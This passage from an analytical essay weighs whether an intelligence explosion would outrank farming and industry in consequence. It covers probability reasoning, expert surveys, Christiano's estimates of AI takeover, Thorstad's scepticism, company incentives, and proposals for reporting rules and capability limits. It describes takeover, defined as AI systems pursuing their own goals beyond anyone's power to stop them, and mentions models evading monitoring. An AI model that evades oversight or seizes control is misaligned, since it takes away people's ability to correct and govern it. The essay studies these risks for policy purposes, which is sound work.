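MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that many of the hardest problems would arise even without an intelligence explosion. They call these "grand challenges", meaning developments whose handling greatly affects how well present and future lives go. An explosion would make remote challenges urgent and leave less time for each. They imagine the twentieth century happening ten times as fast, which would give the Soviet naval officer Vasili Arkhipov less than an hour to persuade his captain not to launch a nuclear torpedo.

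One reply is that people should leave the hard problems to superintelligence. Their lack of time to think would matter less if AI advisers could do years of careful thinking in an afternoon. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that aligned superintelligence could solve some of the challenges. For example, a question in physics or moral philosophy could wait for it if nothing irreversible depended on the answer in the meantime.

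But AI cannot solve a problem that arrives before the AI capable of solving it. Misuse of weaker models might be one such problem, and making superintelligence safe is certainly another. Some solutions also work only if people agree on them early. MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples are reforming slow institutions and agreeing in advance to share power once advanced AI arrives. No country can yet be sure that it will lead, so each has some reason to accept rules that protect the others. A country already far ahead would give up an advantage by accepting them.

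Other choices may be impossible to undo. Russia's territory grew about 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better weapons than its neighbours, and it still benefits from that land despite several changes of regime. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that a country or company with a brief lead in AI could seize resources in space in the same way. They think a settled star system might be easier to defend than to attack, in which case the first division of the stars could last indefinitely.

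Political choices could become just as fixed. A ruler's human supporters change their minds and eventually die, but a government could copy an AI system's loyalties exactly, as earlier governments copied constitutions and scriptures. Two states might have AI systems enforce a treaty so strictly that neither could leave, even if both regretted it. If AI systems turn out to deserve political rights, a rule of one vote per copy would give power to whichever systems copied themselves fastest.

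Several of these examples are very speculative, and all of them could also arise if AI advanced slowly. An intelligence explosion would mainly change who made the decisions and how carefully they made them. Over twenty years, leaders lose elections, researchers find mistakes, and countries can try different rules and compare the results. If the same advances took two years, the people who happened to be in charge at the start might make all of these decisions.

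Governments could try to ban irreversible steps until people had thought about them. For instance, a treaty might impose a thirty-year ban on claiming asteroids. But states would have to agree on the ban and how to enforce it before anyone was strong enough to ignore it.

### How the explosion scores

The next table scores an intelligence explosion beside three of the historical cases, with a separate row for the slow arrival of superintelligence. The AI entries are possible effects, while the farming and industry entries are effects that happened.

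| Development | How much changes | How fast | How long | Dependence on people's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | Nearly all of daily life | Millennia | About 10,000 years so far | Low |
| Industrial Revolution | Income, health, energy use | One to two centuries | Over 200 years so far | Disputed |
| Nuclear weapons | Little so far, possibly everything | A few years | Over 80 years so far | High |
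| Superintelligence over 20 years | Possibly everything | Decades | Possibly permanent | Moderate, with many people involved |
| Superintelligence through an explosion | Possibly everything | Two years or so | Possibly permanent | High, with few people involved |

Almost all of an intelligence explosion's score for size comes from superintelligence itself, which the explosion only makes arrive sooner. If people would use superintelligence for 1,000 years, getting it 18 years sooner accounts for about 1.8 per cent of that time. The score for speed does come from the explosion, but speed alone does not make a development important, as farming shows.

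The explosion's score for dependence on people's choices also comes mostly from the explosion itself rather than from advanced AI in general. A handful of companies and governments would decide whether to let AI take over the last parts of AI research, and what to do in the months that followed. No group of early farmers or factory owners had that much influence. However, if several developers were equally close, one company's refusal might only delay the explosion until a rival went ahead, and each company's choice would then matter much less.

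Permanent effects are the hardest to divide between speed and superintelligence, and the explosion's rank depends mostly on them. Both the fast world and the slow one could end in extinction or in a tyranny that nobody can remove. If the chance of such an outcome is 20 per cent in the fast world and 10 per cent in the slow one, half of the fast world's risk comes from speed. If the chance is 20 per cent in both, all of it comes from superintelligence. The slow world could even be more dangerous, because it spends ten times as long with AI that is good enough to help an attacker but not good enough to protect everyone else.

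Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much the speed of AI progress changes the chance of a permanent disaster. Scott Alexander's estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity, for example, does not separate fast progress from slow. If speed makes such a disaster much more likely, the explosion itself could be more consequential than farming and industry. If it does not, superintelligence might still be the most consequential development, but the explosion would mainly have made it arrive 18 years sooner. That would matter a great deal to people alive at the time, but much less to anyone born a century later.

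## Arguing from high stakes and uncertain evidence

Chan and colleagues write that an intelligence explosion could happen and could have extreme effects, and conclude that governments should urgently prepare for one. That conclusion also depends on whether an explosion is likely enough to justify urgent preparation. A house could catch fire or be hit by a meteorite, but people buy smoke alarms and not meteorite shields because fires are far more likely.

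The argument also relies on the claims that an explosion could happen and that severe harm could follow. If an explosion has a 10 per cent chance of happening, and severe harm then has a 10 per cent chance of following, both claims are true, but the chance of an explosion followed by severe harm is only 1 per cent.

### Multiplying the chances

The calculation is

chance of severe harm = chance of an explosion × chance of severe harm if one happens

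To measure the danger of an explosion in particular, it should count only harm that slower progress would not have caused.

The table uses invented numbers to show how the calculation works. In this example, the harm would be as bad as losing a year of the world's economic output, roughly $100 trillion, and preparation would make it a tenth less likely. The last column gives the most that preparation would be worth.

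| Reader | Chance of an explosion | Chance of severe harm if it happens | Combined chance | Most that preparation is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts both | 2% | 5% | 0.1% | $10 billion |
| Doubts the explosion, fears its effects | 5% | 40% | 2% | $200 billion |
| Expects the explosion, but little harm | 50% | 4% | 2% | $200 billion |
| Expects both | 50% | 40% | 20% | $2 trillion |

All four readers can agree that an explosion is possible and could be disastrous, yet their budgets differ by a factor of 200. The two in the middle would spend the same amount, but probably on different things. Someone who doubts that an explosion is coming should want early warning of one, while someone who already expects it would learn more from research into which harms are likely.

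The chance of an explosion and the chance that it leads to disaster also depend on how "explosion" is defined. If one sudden jump in the pace of progress counts, an explosion is more likely, but the average one is less dangerous. It would be a mistake to combine the chance of an explosion under a loose definition with the chance of disaster under a strict one.

If the harm is human extinction, $100 trillion is far too low. Someone who counts all future generations could raise the figure until any chance above zero justified any cost. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. The same reasoning would support spending everything on any disaster that nobody can rule out. It also leaves out the possibility that preparation makes a catastrophe more likely, for example by giving a government powers that it then abuses. An argument from high stakes therefore also needs evidence for its probabilities.

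### What informed people expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviewers asked whether AI would automate AI research, what companies would do with systems that could do this, and which risks and rules mattered.

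Twenty of the 25 interviewees called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself. But technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on how companies would use systems that can automate AI research, half expected companies to keep them for internal use and a fifth expected a public release. If companies do keep them internal, an intelligence explosion could begin before outsiders had seen the systems causing it.

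The study is better evidence of researchers' reasons than of how many hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, most of whom did not take part. They found some participants through papers on self-improving AI and others through a training programme in AI safety, so people who took the idea seriously were probably overrepresented. The interviews took place before nearly all the evidence from 2026.

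The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is the closest thing to a survey on how AI ranks against earlier technologies. It reports forecasts from a standing panel that began with 339 experts from industry, academia and policy (Tetlock and Karger, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In April and May 2026, panellists estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on forecaster Nate Silver's scale, which puts credit cards at Level 7, electricity at Level 8, agriculture at Level 9 and the rise of humans at Level 10.

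On average, the experts gave AI a 35 per cent chance of ranking at Level 8, 24 per cent at Level 9 and 11 per cent at Level 10. That is about a one in three chance that AI would rank with farming or higher, and a one in nine chance that it would rank above farming. The superforecasters gave almost the same answers. Both groups had raised their estimates since the previous summer, while the public's hardly changed and stayed lower.

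These answers fit the claim that AI "could be" the most consequential technology in history, though the experts put most of their probability on lower levels. They are weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion, because the question covered any path of AI development, and a panellist could choose Level 9 while expecting steady progress.

The panel has also been too cautious about what AI can do, at least in two cases. In the paper published in November 2025, the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. AI solved one ten months later. In the spring survey, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 a model could complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours 80 per cent of the time. METR measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, while the survey was still open. The panel's forecasts about effects on society matter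 more for the ranking, but nobody can check them yet.

Paul Christiano's estimates are much more alarming. In a lecture in Toronto on 9 November, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him defining a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and even a president could not stop them. A week after the lecture, in an interview published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and significantly above 10 per cent if developers proceeded at full speed. He also gave perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if they did not slow down. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports a figure near 50 per cent over three years if the companies take no proactive steps.

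His one-year figures can be separated in the same way as those in the table. If only a superintelligence could take over, a takeover risk above 10 per cent and a one in three chance of superintelligence imply a more than 30 per cent chance that people would lose control of a superintelligence if one were built. Someone who accepted that last figure but thought superintelligence within a year ten times less likely would put the risk of takeover at about 1 per cent, close to the table's second row.

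Christiano's warning deserves attention partly because he was the best-known advocate of a slow takeoff. He also helped invent the main method of training AI from human feedback and formerly headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results from AI within about a month, and to METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic. But his percentages are judgements, and other well-informed people's timelines differ from his by decades. The panel's median expert expected AI able to outperform most professionals at office work to arrive in 2050, assuming it arrives this century.

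### Whether the claim needs extraordinary evidence

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad examines the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, and concludes that it "rests on undersupported growth assumptions". His 2022 working paper of the same title had called those assumptions "implausible". The published wording is milder, since an assumption can lack support and still be true.

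He starts from the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Growth rarely keeps accelerating for long, so a few suggestive arguments are not enough to show that it will. He adds four reasons for doubt: good ideas get harder to find, one slow step can hold back a whole process, physical limits eventually stop any growth, and huge increases in computing power have usually brought much smaller gains in performance.

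Evidence from 2025 and 2026 has weakened Thorstad's case most on the second of these. When he wrote, AI did very little AI research, and it was reasonable to assume that people would remain the bottleneck for a long time. AI now does a large share of the work, and METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. But this is one doubling at one company, and Thorstad asks whether acceleration would continue through many rounds.

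His point about ideas still stands, because estimates of the returns to research effort fall on both sides of the level needed for acceleration. His point about physical limits also stands, but those limits matter less to a burst of progress that lasts only months. He is right about computing power too, since each equal step on an index of AI ability requires multiplying the resources. But a few such steps can make a great difference in practice, as AI's recent progress in mathematics shows.

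How extraordinary the claim is depends on what it is compared with. Erdil and Besiroglu find in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) that standard economic models often predict explosive growth by default once AI can replace people at most or all tasks. On this view, the surprising part is that AI could replace people so widely. But those models describe the economy and do not show that AI research in particular would keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips.

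Even someone who thinks the claim is extraordinary may have to take it seriously after seeing moderately strong evidence. Suppose a reader starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance that an explosion is coming, then sees evidence that is 100 times more likely if one is coming than if it is not. The chance rises to about 9 per cent. If the evidence is only 10 times more likely, the chance rises to about 1 per cent. In both cases the reader should still not expect an explosion, so they can accept Thorstad's conclusion, but either chance could justify some preparation.

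Williams reaches a similar position in defending what he calls "responsible AI scepticism". A responsible sceptic accepts that AI is improving rapidly and does not assume that human abilities depend on something machines cannot copy. The sceptic can still expect self-improvement to be slower than enthusiasts predict, superintelligence to be more uneven and less powerful, and the effects on society to be more gradual. Williams is broadly sympathetic to these doubts but knows of no conclusive argument for them. He therefore thinks sceptics must accept that they may be wrong, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

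He also thinks the enthusiasts have the better forecasting record so far. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. But this record covers predictions about AI's abilities, not its effects on society. The software engineer Ian Duncan points out that many people in 1995 correctly predicted that the internet would be enormous, and that those who expected it to bring a golden age of democratic debate were just as confident.

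### What the companies stand to gain

Duncan (2026), in *Who Owns the Machines?*, accuses a handful of AI companies of using fear to keep the technology from everyone else. The accusation seems plausible, because a large company can afford licences and audits that would ruin a small one. A limit on the most powerful models could also protect companies that are already ahead.

He distinguishes two claims that people who warn about AI tend to make together. The first is that they are the right people to keep AI safe, and he thinks their record and connections are fair evidence about that. The second is that AI is very likely to kill everyone, and he thinks critics should answer that claim on its merits. He rejects it as wrong or wildly overconfident, partly because the probabilities people usually give have no base rate behind them. His main worry is that criminals will use AI to hack poorly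 protected power and water systems.

For an intelligence explosion, this distinction means that a company's interest matters most where outsiders have to take its word. Anyone can check whether growth accelerates in Chan and colleagues' equation, regardless of who wrote it. Readers have reason to give less weight to the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report, because outsiders can't check it.

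The people involved also have different incentives. Some of the people Field and colleagues interviewed thought AI companies exaggerate because they depend on investors. Another said academics who talk about such scenarios risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", which gives them a reason to keep quiet. Only four of the 22 people who signed the September paper list a leading AI developer or Microsoft among their affiliations. Most of the others would gain no customers from regulation, although some work for organisations that depend on public concern about AI.

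Companies also sometimes act against their commercial interest. In November OpenAI published figures on the progress of its models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki's admission that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". A disclosure that helps competitors is better evidence of sincerity than a warning. But OpenAI could still have been acting out of self-interest, since it published the figures in support of limits that would also bind its rivals.

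### Preparing for nothing, or being unprepared

Duncan compares extinction by AI to a planet-killing asteroid, a risk that deserves somebody's attention but should not dominate public policy. The comparison supports some preparation. Governments pay astronomers to look for such asteroids because the search costs little and a warning could be extremely valuable.

If governments prepare for an intelligence explosion that never comes, they will have wasted money and perhaps delayed useful products. If they don't prepare and one does come, they may have months to write rules that normally take years. The second mistake looks worse because its effects could be permanent. Overreaction can also do permanent harm, because people die when a medicine is delayed and governments sometimes keep emergency powers after the emergency ends.

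Chan and colleagues partly avoid this dilemma by asking governments to prepare early and act as the evidence comes in. A government can then have a tool ready without taking on all the drawbacks of using it. For example, data centre operators could work out how to pause particular AI research jobs, even if they never need to.

The first of their three priorities is to find out what is happening inside the companies. Developers use their best research systems internally before anyone else sees them, and current reporting laws either do not adequately cover this use or do not specify what to report. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies send standard reports to governments and outside auditors on how much research AI does, how they decide to give AI a larger role, and what goes wrong. A stricter version would place inspectors permanently inside some companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory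 Commission does at power plants.

Reporting is probably the best value of these measures. It costs little compared with even the most sceptical reader's $10 billion. That reader should want it too, because the data might show that compute or some difficult task is holding progress back. Almost all the researchers in the interview study favoured more transparency, but they were split over "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response if AI crossed them. The main drawback of reporting is that a leaked report could help rivals or foreign governments catch up.

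Another priority, adapting to the effects, includes many measures that would be useful even without an explosion. Better treatments for engineered viruses would help against Smith's angry teenager. Emergency plans for mass unemployment or a dangerous AI system would be useful even if AI advanced over 20 years. Giving journalists and civic groups access to AI that can detect unlawful uses of AI would help limit the power of an ordinary government.

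### Setting a speed limit

The remaining priority, steering and constraining an explosion, includes the proposals with the largest downsides. One would limit how much AI's abilities may increase within a given period. If no explosion were coming, such a limit would needlessly delay AI's benefits, and a government might abuse it to favour one company.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits of this kind in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want leading companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to raise the limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI says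 it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind.

Their suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, with lower scores meaning better predictions. A model that typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and one that typically gives it one quarter has a perplexity of 4. Pachocki had proposed that companies agree not to go below a certain score until they could better understand and monitor their models.

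However, companies split text into pieces of different sizes, so their scores are not directly comparable. Suppose two models each give a certain word a probability of one quarter. One treats the word as one piece and has a perplexity of 4. The other splits it into two pieces, gives each a probability of one half, and has a perplexity of 2, although it predicts the word no better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, warns that because of this difference, comparing scores directly would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than OpenAI's. Scoring the same text per character would fix that problem, but not the ones Anthropic raised.

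Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomes shared measures and publishes Anthropic's own figures, but objects that this one covers only pre-training and misses what models learn afterwards, when developers reward them for solving problems. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the article, gives his example. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicts text better than its o3, but scores 137 on Anthropic's index of overall ability, while o3 scores 149. A limit based on prediction would therefore have stopped the weaker model first.

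Kaplan adds that developers could, at almost no cost, make their score look worse without weakening the model. They might also put more effort into the later stage of training, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. He would also track the abilities of finished models, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

The last of these is the most relevant to an intelligence explosion, but it is very hard to measure. METR needed months of access to Anthropic to produce an estimate, and the range was still wide. A forecasting researcher in the interview study said that the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it tracks the danger people are worried about. For example, perplexity is easy to write into an agreement, but the speed-up from AI is closer to what the agreement is meant to control.

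A limit can also fail if a rival steals what the cautious company has built. Christiano therefore wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms now, until they can protect those algorithms from theft. According to Constantin, Christiano expects the security work to take months, possibly six to twelve, and admits that few people share his view. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues for starting with a slowdown by American companies alone, because Chinese companies would then have weaker models to learn from and worse methods to steal, so China would slow down somewhat too.

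That argument is weaker if Chinese developers can make most of the progress themselves, because the United States would then lose part of its lead by halting. A halt would also immediately begin to deprive people of the benefits of better AI, whether or not an explosion was coming. The sceptic in the first row of the table could support reporting rules and still reasonably refuse a year's halt, while someone who accepted Christiano's estimates would see the same halt as a small sacrifice.
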